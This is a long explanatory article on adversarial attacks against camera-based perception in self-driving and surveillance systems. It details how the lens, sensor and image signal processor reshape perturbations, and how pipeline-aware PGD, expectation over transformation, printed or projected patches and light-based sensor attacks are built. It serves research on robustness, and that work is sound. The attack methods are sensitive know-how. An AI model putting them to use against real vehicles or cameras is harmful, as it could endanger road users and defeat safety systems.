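# Adversarial attacks on camera-based perception in self-driving and surveillance systems: how the imaging pipeline affects attacks and robustness

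## What does a camera do to a scene before a neural network sees it, and what is an adversarial attack?

An adversarial attack on a camera-based system is a deliberate change to a scene, a camera or an image that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. The network may classify traffic signs for a car or find people in surveillance images. It usually works well on ordinary photographs, but the attacker searches for an input on which it fails. Early research, from 2013 onwards, mostly used digital image files. Changing each pixel value by an amount too small for a person to notice was enough to change the network's label.

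Light passes through a camera's lens and falls on a sensor. An image signal processor (ISP), which can be hardware or software, then turns the sensor's readings into an ordinary colour picture for the network. The whole chain, including any compression and resizing, is called the imaging pipeline. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) argued that this pipeline can destroy an adversarial pattern, amplify it or introduce a new one, so two cameras feeding the same network may respond quite differently to the same attack. Most earlier attack research had assumed that the pipeline had no effect.

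### From the scene to RAW numbers

A camera lens spreads the light from each point of the scene over a small spot on the sensor, where a perfect lens would focus it to a single point. The shape of this spot is called the point spread function (PSF). The image on the sensor is the sum of these overlapping spots, so detail much finer than a spot blurs into its surroundings before the camera's electronics process it. The spot's shape also changes across the frame, so *All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) models the lens with a PSF that varies with position.

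The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, which turn photons into electrons. A photodiode measures the amount of light but cannot distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of colour filters called the colour filter array. The usual mosaic is the Bayer pattern, which Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. In each block of four pixels, two sit under green filters, one under red and one under blue. Some other mosaics replace some of the coloured filters with clear ones, and the chip designer Arm (2022) lists automotive image signal processors (ISPs) that accept them.

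Zhang and colleagues write the reading of a single pixel at column u and row v as

I(u, v) = b + n_q + κ · min( e_s , n_d + n_I + Σ_λ e(u, v, λ) )

In the formula, e(u, v, λ) is the number of electrons collected at position (u, v) for light of wavelength λ, and the sum runs over all wavelengths. Dark noise, n_d, and dark current, n_I, add electrons that don't come from the scene's light. Dark noise follows a normal distribution, while dark current follows a Poisson distribution and depends on the sensor's temperature. The well holds at most e_s electrons, its well capacity, and the min discards any excess. The gain κ, which photographers know as the ISO setting, then scales what is left. An analogue-to-digital converter rounds the result to one of a fixed set of values, which introduces the small quantisation error n_q. The black level, b, is the sensor's reading in total darkness.

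Saturation and noise at the sensor explain much of what later happens to an adversarial pattern. A pixel's reading rises in proportion to the light until the pixel saturates, after which extra light makes no difference. If a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons, two parts of a sunlit poster that would have produced 11,000 and 15,000 both read as 10,000, and any pattern in that difference is lost. Dim light makes the reading noisier because photons arrive irregularly. A count that averages 10,000 typically varies by about 100, or one per cent, while a count that averages 100 varies by about 10, or ten per cent. Raising the gain amplifies the signal and the noise equally. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (Cho, Ferradans and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the ISO value as a proxy for how noisy a RAW image is.

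The converter's resolution also varies. A typical phone sensor distinguishes 1,024 levels, according to *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), and the sensors of larger cameras distinguish 4,096 to 16,384. Many cheaper sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows one after another, so a light that flickers during the exposure leaves stripes across the frame.

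The sensor outputs a RAW image, in which each pixel holds one number, for one colour. The image needs further processing before it looks like an ordinary photograph.

### From RAW numbers to the network's input

The ISP first subtracts the black level, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners, where the lens delivers less light. Later steps change the image more.

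White balance removes the colour of the lighting, so a white wall looks white under a yellow lamp. The ISP divides each colour channel by an estimate of how strongly the light source registers in that channel. Most cameras make this estimate from the captured image, so a large coloured object in one corner can in principle shift the colours everywhere else.

Demosaicing fills in the two colours that each pixel did not record, so two-thirds of the colour values in the output are estimates. In the supplement to their paper, Phan and colleagues describe the simplest version, bilinear demosaicing, which sets each missing value to the average of the nearest recorded values of the same colour. If the reading of one red pixel rises by 8 units, the red value rises by 8 at that pixel, by 4 at the four pixels beside it, and by 2 at the four diagonal neighbours. A change to one reading therefore affects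 nine pixels. Commercial demosaicing tries not to average across edges, so how the change spreads depends on the surrounding pixels.

Denoising averages away random variation. One of the software ISPs in the same supplement uses a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, giving more weight to pixels that are close by and similar in colour. This removes faint speckle, whatever its source, and preserves strong edges. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ILLRAW*, a paper on detecting objects in RAW images, that denoising can also remove real fine structure, especially in dark areas and near overexposed ones.

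Colour correction multiplies the three channels by a three-by-three matrix, so each output colour is a mixture of all three inputs. Tone mapping then applies a curve that compresses the sensor's 10 to 14 bits into the 8 to 10 bits of an ordinary image. The common gamma curve is steep in the shadows and flat in the highlights, so the same difference in RAW values becomes larger in a dark region than in a bright one. Sharpening pushes each pixel further from the average of its neighbours, which exaggerates both wanted and unwanted fine detail.

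JPEG compression and resizing often follow. JPEG compression splits the picture into small blocks and stores the finest detail in each block least precisely. Resizing fits the frame to the network's input. If the full width of a 1,920-pixel frame is shrunk to 224 pixels for a classifier, each input pixel represents between eight and nine columns of the original. *FreqAdapt* (2026), another paper on RAW detection, notes that running such steps in sequence accumulates errors and loses information. Some recent detectors read RAW data directly for this reason, but most still take the finished picture as input.

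### Two ISPs compared

Textbooks don't always give these steps in the same order, and real chips vary more. The supplement by Phan and colleagues describes two hardware ISPs that they attacked: the Mali-C71, which Arm designed for driver-assistance systems, and the Myriad 2, a low-power vision processor from Movidius, which Intel later bought.

| Step | Arm Mali-C71 | Movidius Myriad 2 |
|---|---|---|
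| 1 | Fusion of several exposures | White balance |
| 2 | High-dynamic-range processing of the RAW image | Sigma denoising |
| 3 | Noise reduction, with correction of colour fringes from the lens | Lens shading correction |
| 4 | Vignetting correction and tone mapping | RAW filter |
| 5 | Demosaicing | Demosaicing |
| 6 | High-dynamic-range tone mapping | Separate processing of brightness and colour (local tone mapping, denoising, sharpening, median filtering), then recombination |
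| 7 | Colour correction | Global tone mapping |

The Myriad 2 and Mali-C71 pipelines contain different stages. The Myriad 2 pipeline sharpens the image and denoises its colour separately from its brightness. The Mali-C71 diagram has no sharpening stage, and Arm's comparison table lists colour noise reduction as absent from the C71AE but present on the later C78AE. The Mali-C71 starts by merging several exposures, which the Myriad 2 pipeline does not do.

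The order of operations differs too. Both chips apply tone mapping twice, but the Mali-C71 does so once before demosaicing and once after, while the Myriad 2 does so only after. The order matters because averaging pixels before applying a tone curve gives a different result from averaging them afterwards. Take two neighbouring pixels with values 0 and 100, and a curve that maps a value v to 10√v. Averaging first gives 50, which the curve turns into about 71. Applying the curve first leaves 0 and 100 unchanged, and their average is 50. Demosaicing and denoising are both forms of averaging, so two chips with the same list of operations can still produce different pictures.

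Knowing which chip a camera uses is also not enough to know how it processes an image. Phan and colleagues assembled the Myriad 2 sequence in the table themselves, since developers build their own processing graph on that chip. Movidius (2014) advertised more than twenty programmable hardware blocks for the purpose. Texas Instruments' vision processor filters noise and adjusts contrast before demosaicing, and engineers can bypass the noise filter when they don't need a better-looking image. Delbracio and colleagues write that two manufacturers can buy identical ISP hardware and tune it to different tastes, and that some sell the same camera with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Arm's *The Future of the AI-Defined Vehicle* describes a newer automotive ISP, the Mali-C720AE, with two parallel pipelines, one for computer vision and one for human viewing,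 so the image on a driver's screen may differ from the one the network receives.

### Perturbations, targets and access

To define an attack precisely, let x be the input to the camera, h the camera, and g the network, so that the prediction is g(h(x)). In physical attacks, x is the scene and h covers everything from the lens onwards. In experiments that alter sensor readings directly, x is the RAW image and h is the ISP alone. The network g returns a probability for each class, and its decision is the class with the highest probability.

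An adversarial perturbation is a change δ, found by optimisation, that makes g(h(x + δ)) wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, called the target class t. For example, the attacker may want a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign. An untargeted attack succeeds with any error.

To keep δ inconspicuous, researchers usually bound its size with a norm. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, describes the three common choices. The L0 norm counts how many pixels change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, so a bound of ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε lets every pixel change by up to ε. A bound is meaningful only if it specifies where it applies. Eight brightness levels is a different limit in a finished image,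 in a RAW file and on a display in front of the lens, because h lies between them.

How an attacker finds δ depends on their access to the system. With white-box access, the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output changes with a small change in each input value. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. In a camera-based system, access to g and h can differ, since an attacker may have the weights of g but know almost nothing about h. Commercial ISPs are proprietary and provide no gradients.

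An attacker could in theory estimate the gradients from queries, but Phan and colleagues rejected this method because it takes a few thousand queries per image, and their hardware took three seconds per capture. At 3,000 queries, one image would take two and a half hours. Instead, they trained a neural network to imitate the ISP, called a proxy ISP, and took the gradients from that. Arm now sells a differentiable model of the Mali-C720AE, intended for tuning image quality. An attacker could in principle use it the same way.

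The attacker can also build the attack on their own system and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools a different system. In their survey, Guesmi and colleagues call such attacks grey-box, while the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) counts them among black-box methods. An attack can transfer between networks (same image, different g) or between cameras (same g, different h). Transfer between cameras received far less attention for most of the field's history. In both cases, the transfer rate is the share of attacks made for one system that also work on the other.

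### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. For a targeted attack through a camera, it repeats the update

δ ← Π( δ − α · sign( ∇L( g(h(x + δ)), t ) ) )

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network assigns a high probability to t. Its gradient with respect to δ is ∇L, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that brings δ back inside the bound.

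In an invented example, ε = 8 and α = 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker starts from a random δ within the bound, and after some steps δ is +7 at a pixel whose original value is 100. Running x + δ through the camera and the network gives the current loss, and working backwards through both gives the gradient. At this pixel the gradient is −0.03, so making the pixel brighter would lower the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves the pixel up by the full step of 2, and δ becomes +9. Because this exceeds the bound, the projection cuts δ back to +8, and the pixel ends the step at 108. At another pixel, the gradient is +0.4 and δ is −3, so δ moves down to −5 and needs no correction. PGD updates every pixel at once in this way, then computes a new gradient for the next step.

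An untargeted attack instead increases the loss for the correct label. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the unaltered image.

Mądry and colleagues treated PGD as the benchmark because, when they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They used small digital images (handwritten digits and thumbnails) and exact gradients, and neither condition holds behind a hardware ISP. By the chain rule, the gradient in the update is the network's gradient multiplied by the camera's. A classifier-only attack leaves out the camera's gradient, as if h returned its input unchanged. A pipeline-aware attack estimates it using a model of h, so the quality of the attack depends on the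 quality of that model.

### Patches and expectation over transformation

No one can paint a change of eight brightness levels across a whole street, so attackers in the physical world tend to make a noticeable change to a small area instead. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the adversarial patch, a printed sticker that can have any colours within its outline. The researchers photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled it a banana with 97 per cent confidence. When they placed the sticker beside the banana, VGG16 labelled the scene a toaster with 99 per cent confidence.

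Such a patch has to work wherever it happens to lie, and an ordinary perturbation does not. Optimise δ for one photograph, then tilt the print or dim the lights, and it often stops working. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by making the variation part of the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for an altered object x′ that maximises

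E_τ [ log P( t | τ(x′) ) − λ · d( τ(x′), τ(x) ) ]

Here τ is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of distance or lighting, and E_τ is the average over many such transformations. The first term rewards a high probability for the target class after the transformation. The second penalises visible difference from the original object x, where d measures colour distance and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, the computer draws a few new transformations at each step, averages their gradients and uses the result to update x′. Brown and colleagues trained their patch similarly, but also averaged over background images and positions. They left out the penalty because they did not mind if people noticed the patch.

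The best-known product of EOT is a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82, another wrong class in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labeled that way in 59 of 100 photographs. Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be more visible to withstand a wider range of transformations.

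The transformations for the printed objects included camera noise, lighting changes and errors in the printed colours. These model a camera only crudely, because random noise does not behave like demosaicing, which is deterministic and depends on the neighbouring pixels, or like a tone curve that adapts to the region around it. EOT can also use a better camera model. Replacing τ(x′) with h(τ(x′)) in the first term optimises the pattern through a particular camera, and averaging over several different h optimises it to work on all of them. For years, hardly anyone tested whether the extra effort was worthwhile. EOT-style rotations, rescalings and brightness changes remain a common way to test patches, according to *AdvScene* (2026), largely because they take little computation to run on a pasted image.

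### Where an attacker can act

The notation also distinguishes the points at which an attack can enter. An attacker who changes the scene replaces x with x + δ, and the change has to survive all of h. Printed patches and attacks with light are both of this kind. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. They describe another with reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day and take effect only when headlights hit them at night.

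An attacker with access to the lens can change h itself. For example, a translucent film on the glass disturbs every frame in the same way, whatever the camera points at. The film is out of focus, so it can only add soft shapes.

In an attack on the sensor, the disturbance enters after the optics and before the ISP, and it need not resemble anything in the scene. Coloured lights that flicker too fast for people to notice may cause stripes in the image because of the rolling shutter, and strong or infrared light can distort the sensor's readings from a distance. *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, lists both infrared and strong light among its camera attacks. Electromagnetic interference can reach the electronics without any light, and *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) is about detecting such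 attacks.

The last place an attacker can intervene is the digital image, after the camera has produced it. The prediction becomes g(h(x) + δ), so δ reaches the network without passing through the camera. *Safety in Embodied AI* cites a demonstrated attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. This setting is the simplest mathematically, but it is the hardest for most outsiders to reach because it requires access to the system itself. Guesmi and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that the attacker controls only the surroundings.

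## How does the camera pipeline weaken, strengthen or change an adversarial pattern?

For a small adversarial pattern, one matrix sums up the camera's effect. If δ is a small change to the scene x, then

h(x + δ) ≈ h(x) + J δ

where J is the camera's Jacobian. Each entry of J is the amount by which one value in the finished picture changes when one value in the scene rises by one unit. The attacker designs δ, and the network receives Jδ.

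An attacker can use the same matrix to find which changes are worth making. Let q be the gradient of the loss with respect to the finished picture. The pattern changes the loss by about q · (Jδ), which equals (Jᵀq) · δ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The useful gradient at the scene is therefore Jᵀq, whereas a classifier-only attack follows q. Phan and colleagues give the same chain rule in their supplement and conclude that estimating J directly is impractical. Even with one brightness value per pixel, J has about 2.5 billion entries for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

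J describes the camera's response to one scene at one exposure, and only when δ is small enough that the response is proportional to it. A printed patch often makes δ far larger than that.

### One pattern through two cameras

Identical networks can receive the same adversarial pattern at different strengths if their cameras process images differently. For example, a pattern that alternates between +4 and −4 might be added to a row of grey pixels. If the first camera replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the change at a brightened pixel is 0.25 × (−4) + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 0, so the pattern disappears. If the second camera sharpens the image with the weights −0.5, 2 and −0.5, the same pixel changes by 2 + 8 + 2 = 12, three times the original amount.

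| Change to the scene | After the averaging camera | After the sharpening camera |
|---|---|---|
| +4, −4, +4, −4 | 0 | ±12 |
| +4, +4, −4, −4 | ±2 | ±8 |
| +4 everywhere | +4 | +4 |

Broader patterns come through both cameras more evenly, and a uniform change passes untouched because each set of weights adds up to 1.

The averaging camera also illustrates what an attacker gains from knowing J. Suppose q alternates between 3 and −1 along the row, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 4 to raise the loss. A classifier-only attack follows the signs of q and adds +4, −4, +4, −4. Applied directly to the network's input, this would raise the loss by 12 + 4 = 16 per pair of pixels, but the camera averages the changes to zero. A pipeline-aware attack follows the signs of Jᵀq instead, which equals 1 at every pixel, so it brightens the whole row by 4. Averaging preserves that change, and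 the loss rises by 12 − 4 = 8 per pair. This is the largest increase possible through the camera, and half of what is possible without it.

Some attackers take a short cut between these two methods. They photograph the pattern to measure the true loss, but treat J as the identity matrix when they compute the gradient. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, argue that brightening a pixel in a print also brightens it in the photograph, so the gradient keeps the right sign, and PGD uses only the sign. With an iPhone 13 Pro and six test images, the short cut reduced the network's correct answers from three to none at a bound of 4 levels out of 255. But the argument holds only if each output pixel depends mainly on the matching input pixel. In the averaging example, half of the signs would be wrong and the attack would stall. Xu and colleagues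 found that their attack remained much weaker than a purely digital one. They suspected that this was because imperfect cropping assigns gradients to the wrong pixels and because printing and capture narrow the range of pixel values.

### Lens, sensor and colour filters

Lens blur is an averaging operation like the one in the example, but in two dimensions. It weakens high-frequency patterns, which vary from one pixel to the next, and passes low-frequency ones, which vary slowly. When Phan and colleagues optimised attacks through two different lenses, the perturbations for each lens had distinctive frequencies. They interpret this as the optimiser using the detail each lens transmits.

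Blur obstructs attacks that depend on fine detail, but attacks can also work at low frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that ordinary perturbations concentrate in the middle and high frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), however, confined PGD to one frequency band at a time when attacking models that answer questions about images. The low-frequency version succeeded in 79 per cent of cases and the high-frequency version in 82 per cent. These tests were digital and did not involve a lens, but they suggest that blur removes particular patterns and leaves the network's weakness in place. Blur can also cause errors itself. Zhao and Li (2020), in *Blurring Fools the Network*, changed a classifier's answers with carefully chosen Gaussian blur.

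At the sensor, exposure scales the pattern and the scene together. *RawVLA* (2026), a study of image processing for robot arms, represents exposure time and gain with a single multiplier on the RAW values. Doubling that multiplier also doubles the pattern, until pixels saturate. For a saturated pixel, the corresponding entries of J are zero, so the gradient does not show that a much darker scene would change the reading. Clipping at the end of the ISP has the same effect. With a ceiling of 255, a pixel at 250 can fall by 8 but rise by only 5.

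Rounding at the converter matters much less. A change of 8 parts in 255 covers about 128 steps of a 12-bit sensor. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested far coarser rounding using Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which spreads rounding error across neighbouring pixels. With eight levels, most of the adversarial signal remained, and accuracy under the strongest attack was 6.4 per cent.

The colour filters can turn one pattern into another. Suppose grey vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternately raise and lower the sensor's readings by 4. A Bayer mosaic has red filters in every second column and blue filters in the columns between. If the bright stripes fall on the red columns, every red reading rises by 4 and every blue reading falls by 4. Half the green readings rise and half fall, so they average out. Bilinear demosaicing then turns the grey stripes into an even reddish tint with some fine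 green texture. If the stripes shift sideways by one pixel, the tint becomes blue instead.

Photographers call this effect moiré. *NTIRE 2020 Challenge on Image Demoireing* (2020) attributes it to scene detail close to the resolution of the filter grid, as in clothing or the tiles of a distant building. Photographs of screens are especially prone to it because screen pixels form a regular grid, and *AIM 2019 Challenge on Image Demoireing* (2019) notes that ISPs often produce strong moiré in these photographs. Displaying an attack on a screen may therefore test a somewhat different pattern from printing it. In both cases, lens blur weakens the finest stripes before they reach the filters.

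### White balance, noise reduction and tone

Automatic white balance makes each pixel's output depend on distant pixels. The simplest method assumes that the whole frame averages to grey. If each channel averages 100 and a red poster raises the red average to 110, the ISP multiplies every red value by 100/110, which lowers red by about 9 per cent across the frame. A Jacobian that covers only a pixel's neighbourhood does not include this effect.

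Denoising removes faint patterns more effectively than bold ones. In the bilateral filter that Phan and colleagues used, the weighting by colour has a spread of 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1. A neighbouring pixel at a colour distance of 0.05 keeps about 94 per cent of its weight, so the filter averages away a barely visible perturbation. At a distance of 0.4 it keeps under 2 per cent, so a patch's strong edges survive. The linear approximation can therefore mislead an attacker, because a pattern that fails at low strength may succeed at a higher one.

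*ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ISP also turns independent noise in the RAW readings into textures shared across neighbouring pixels and colour channels. This is another reason EOT's random noise is only a crude model of a camera.

Colour correction tends to exaggerate differences between channels. In an invented but typical matrix, the output red is 1.6 times the input red, minus 0.4 times the green, minus 0.2 times the blue. A grey change of +4 in all three input channels raises the output red by 4. A change of +4 in red and −4 in green and blue raises it by 6.4 + 1.6 + 0.8 = 8.8.

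A common tone curve maps a brightness v between 0 and 1 to v^(1/2.2). Its slope is about 2.3 at a brightness of 0.05 and about 0.5 at 0.8, so the same small RAW perturbation comes out over four times stronger in the darker region. The curve amplifies sensor noise there by the same factor, which reduces the attacker's advantage. For large changes, the slope at the starting brightness gives a poor estimate of the effect. Brightening a region from 0.05 to 0.25 raises the output by 0.28, compared with 0.47 estimated from the slope at 0.05.

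Local tone mapping adjusts each region according to its surroundings, so a bright patch can alter the contrast of objects beside it.

An attacker can often compensate for the colour and tone steps. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* treats colour correction and tone mapping as invertible in its baseline pipeline and attributes most of the distortion there to denoising and demosaicing. The attacker can apply the inverse of an invertible step in advance if the bound on δ and the range of printable colours allow it, but no advance correction can restore detail that averaging removes.

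### Compression and resizing

JPEG expresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs against deepfake training, measured how much strength remained after rounding. The average level of a block kept at least about 95 per cent at every quality setting tested, and the lowest frequencies kept 80 to 90 per cent. At quality 50, the highest frequencies kept only 15 to 20 per cent.

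JPEG's rounding makes the linear approximation useless here. Suppose JPEG rounds to multiples of 20 and one wave has strength 8, which rounds to 0. Raising the strength by 1 has no effect, but raising it by 3 gives 11, which rounds to 20, so the output changes by almost seven times as much as the input. The exact derivative is zero almost everywhere, so attackers use a smooth approximation of JPEG to get a usable gradient. Some attacks partly survive even without this approximation. In *BadWorld* (2026), an attack on models that generate video from a still image, JPEG compression and a smoothing filter reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

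The effect of resizing depends on the algorithm. The nearest-neighbour method keeps one source pixel for each output pixel, so shrinking an image by a factor of 8.6 in each direction keeps about one pixel in 73. Changing the others has no effect on the output, and an attacker who knows the method can change only the pixels that will be kept. Image-scaling attacks use this to turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat when the image is shrunk, and *Adversarial RAW* (2022) applies such an attack to the imaging pipeline. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) identifies the unequal treatment of pixels as the root cause and lists area scaling, which averages whole blocks, among the preventive measures. Averaging reduces the effect of changing one of the kept pixels to about 1/73 of what it was. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) finds that antialiasing,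 which samples more source pixels, would force the attacker to alter the image extensively.

Distance shrinks a patch in much the same way. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, built patches from irregular blocks of uniform colour, which lose less when neighbouring colours mix. They measured average precision, a score for detection quality, so a lower score means a stronger attack. A person detector scored 92 with a patch of random colours, 25 with a conventional adversarial patch and 16 with the better of two block patches. Simplifying a patch into blocks after training gave 31, a weaker attack than with no simplification, so the block constraint must be part of the optimisation from the start. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 blocks were too coarse to be effective.

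Bagley and colleagues then showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, 2 to 9 metres from the camera. The block patches beat the conventional one at most distances. All the trained patches generally weakened as the camera moved away, but with large, irregular spikes, which the researchers attributed to factors such as ambient light and losses in the imaging process.

### Printed and photographed attacks

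In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made the first systematic measurements of how a camera affects adversarial images. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a Nexus 5X phone in normal indoor light, cropped out each image and classified it with Inception v3. They did not try to model the camera.

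Their main measure is the destruction rate, the share of misclassified adversarial images that the network classifies correctly once they are photographed. It includes only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The table shows the rates for randomly chosen images. The least-likely-class method is an iterative attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

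| Attack method | Destruction rate, bound of 16/255 | Destruction rate, bound of 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 12.5% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 40.4% | 71.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 72.2% | 82.1% |

The fast method, the crudest of the attacks, survived photography best. At the larger bound, Inception v3's accuracy on the fast method's pictures was 36 per cent both before and after photography, compared with 80 per cent on photographs of the clean pictures. The iterative least-likely-class attack was far stronger on the original files, cutting accuracy to 1 per cent, but accuracy recovered to 60 per cent in the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtle patterns that photography destroys. They also tested pictures that the network had confidently misclassified in digital form. For the iterative attacks at this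 bound, the destruction rate was higher among these pictures than among random ones, so a confident error on the digital file did not indicate that the attack would survive photography.

To separate the influences, they applied simple changes to 1,000 digital images at the larger bound. Brightness and contrast changes destroyed under 5 per cent of the fast and basic iterative examples, and under 20 per cent of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90 per cent of the iterative examples. This agrees with the Jacobian account, in which rescaling a pattern harms it less than averaging it away. The tests altered finished images, so they did not measure the effect of the same operations on RAW data.

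### Three cameras and a projector

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) compared digital and printed patches against two object detectors. They computed patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, and photographed the objects from half a metre with a ZED2i stereo camera. Without a patch, the detectors' average confidence was 0.97. Pasting the patches into the images digitally lowered it to 0.66, but printing the same patches on a professional press and sticking them on the objects lowered it only to 0.90.

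To find out why, they photographed patches with three cameras and compared the photos with the digital versions. They also photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds. The table gives averages of their figures for each camera.

| Camera | Digital against printed patch: L2 distance | Pixels that differ | Repeated shots of one scene: L2 distance | Pixels that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZED2i stereo camera | 15,552 | 99.4% | 10,066 | 89.5% |
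| iPhone 16 | 11,755 | 99.2% | 4,880 | 73.6% |
| YI dash camera | 15,349 | 99.4% | 9,847 | 71.7% |

Biton and colleagues blame inaccurate printed colours and noise during capture. Both are plausible, but the table is weak evidence for the first. Most pixels differ between two shots of an unchanged scene, so a difference in 99 per cent of pixels is little evidence of a printing error. The iPhone's smaller L2 distances also don't show that attacks survive better on it, because L2 distance depends on image size and the confidence scores come only from the ZED2i.

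A physical test can also change which attack looks best. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that strips around a car were the most effective layout in digital tests, but a patch on the roof worked better after printing and aerial photography. Small experiments may not detect a gap between simulated and physical results. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reports a rate of 12.1 per cent in simulation, but its physical sample could establish only an upper bound of 13.3 per cent. It also reports that its data could not have separated the effects of printer, lighting and simulated materials.

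Biton and colleagues conclude that attackers should optimise patches through a real camera. Their system projects a patch onto the object, photographs it, updates the patch and repeats, so every update reflects the effects of the actual surface, light and camera. With a patch that was computed digitally and then printed, the detector YOLOv3 had a confidence of 1.00 for a stop sign and 0.96 for a model car. With patches learned by projection, its confidence fell to 0 for the sign and 0.16 for the car.

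This comparison changes the medium as well as how the patches were computed, and a projector adds light to the scene while a sticker doesn't. The projected patches had an average L2 distance from the clean scene of about 26,300, against 6,600 for the printed ones. The largest change at any pixel averaged 219 levels for projection and 49 for print. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a stronger signal. Projecting the digitally computed patches too would have helped show how much, but the study's three scenarios don't include that test. The projection method also needs a stationary object with a suitable surface and a clear line of sight.

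With a model of the camera, an attacker doesn't have to photograph the pattern after every update. For *TRAP*, an attack on robot controllers, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted a small neural network to the colour changes caused by printing and capture, and included it in the optimisation. A model of colour alone can't reproduce the mixing of neighbouring pixels. Phan and colleagues modelled the lens and ISP together, which raised their attack's success rate from near zero to near 100%. The resulting perturbation was more visible and more structured than one computed without the camera model, although both had the same bound.

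## How do attacks tuned to the camera compare with attacks tuned only to the classifier?

An attack optimised through a model of the camera can succeed on almost every image at a strength where an attack optimised for the network alone almost always fails. Phan and colleagues tested both kinds on the same lens, ISP and network, with the same limit on the change to each pixel. The classifier-only attack produced the intended wrong label 0.1 per cent of the time, and the pipeline-aware attack up to 95 per cent. They were mainly interested in attacks that fool one camera without affecting others that use the same network, and Guesmi and colleagues credit them with pioneering such attacks on ISPs. Other experiments suggest that the gap is much smaller when any wrong label counts as a success.

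### The test bench

Phan and colleagues displayed photographs on a computer monitor and captured them with an industrial camera on a tripod, a FLIR Blackfly S with a 12-bit Sony sensor. One computer controlled both the monitor and the camera, so the team could test thousands of images without printing them. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection covering 1,000 kinds of object. Their classifier, ResNet-101, labels 76.4 per cent of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly.

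The camera took either of two lenses. The first was a commercial Fujinon lens with a proprietary design and a 54-degree field of view. The second was a Cooke triplet, a classic three-element design, with a 25-degree field of view. The team optimised the triplet for sharpness and made it from acrylic plastic.

Two of the four ISPs were the hardware chips described earlier, the Arm Mali-C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2. The other two were simple programs. One applied only white balance and bilinear demosaicing, and the other added a bilateral filter to remove noise. All four could process the same RAW file, so any difference between their results came from the ISP and not from the light, the lens or the sensor noise.

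ISPs also render colours differently, and a network trained on one style can be less accurate on another. Phan and colleagues retrained ResNet-101 on images from the ISPs so that these errors would not be mistaken for effects of the attack. Their method assumes that the network is more than 70 per cent accurate on images from every ISP.

To test the ISP attacks, they photographed the unaltered image, added the perturbation to the RAW file and passed the result to the ISP. To test the lens attacks, they added the perturbation to the image on the monitor, so the perturbation passed through the lens and the sensor before reaching the ISP. The lens tests always used the Mali-C71 as the ISP.

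At 3,000 queries per image, estimating gradients without a proxy would have taken about 104 days for all 1,000 images in the first setup and 174 days in the second, where each capture took five seconds.

### Training the proxy

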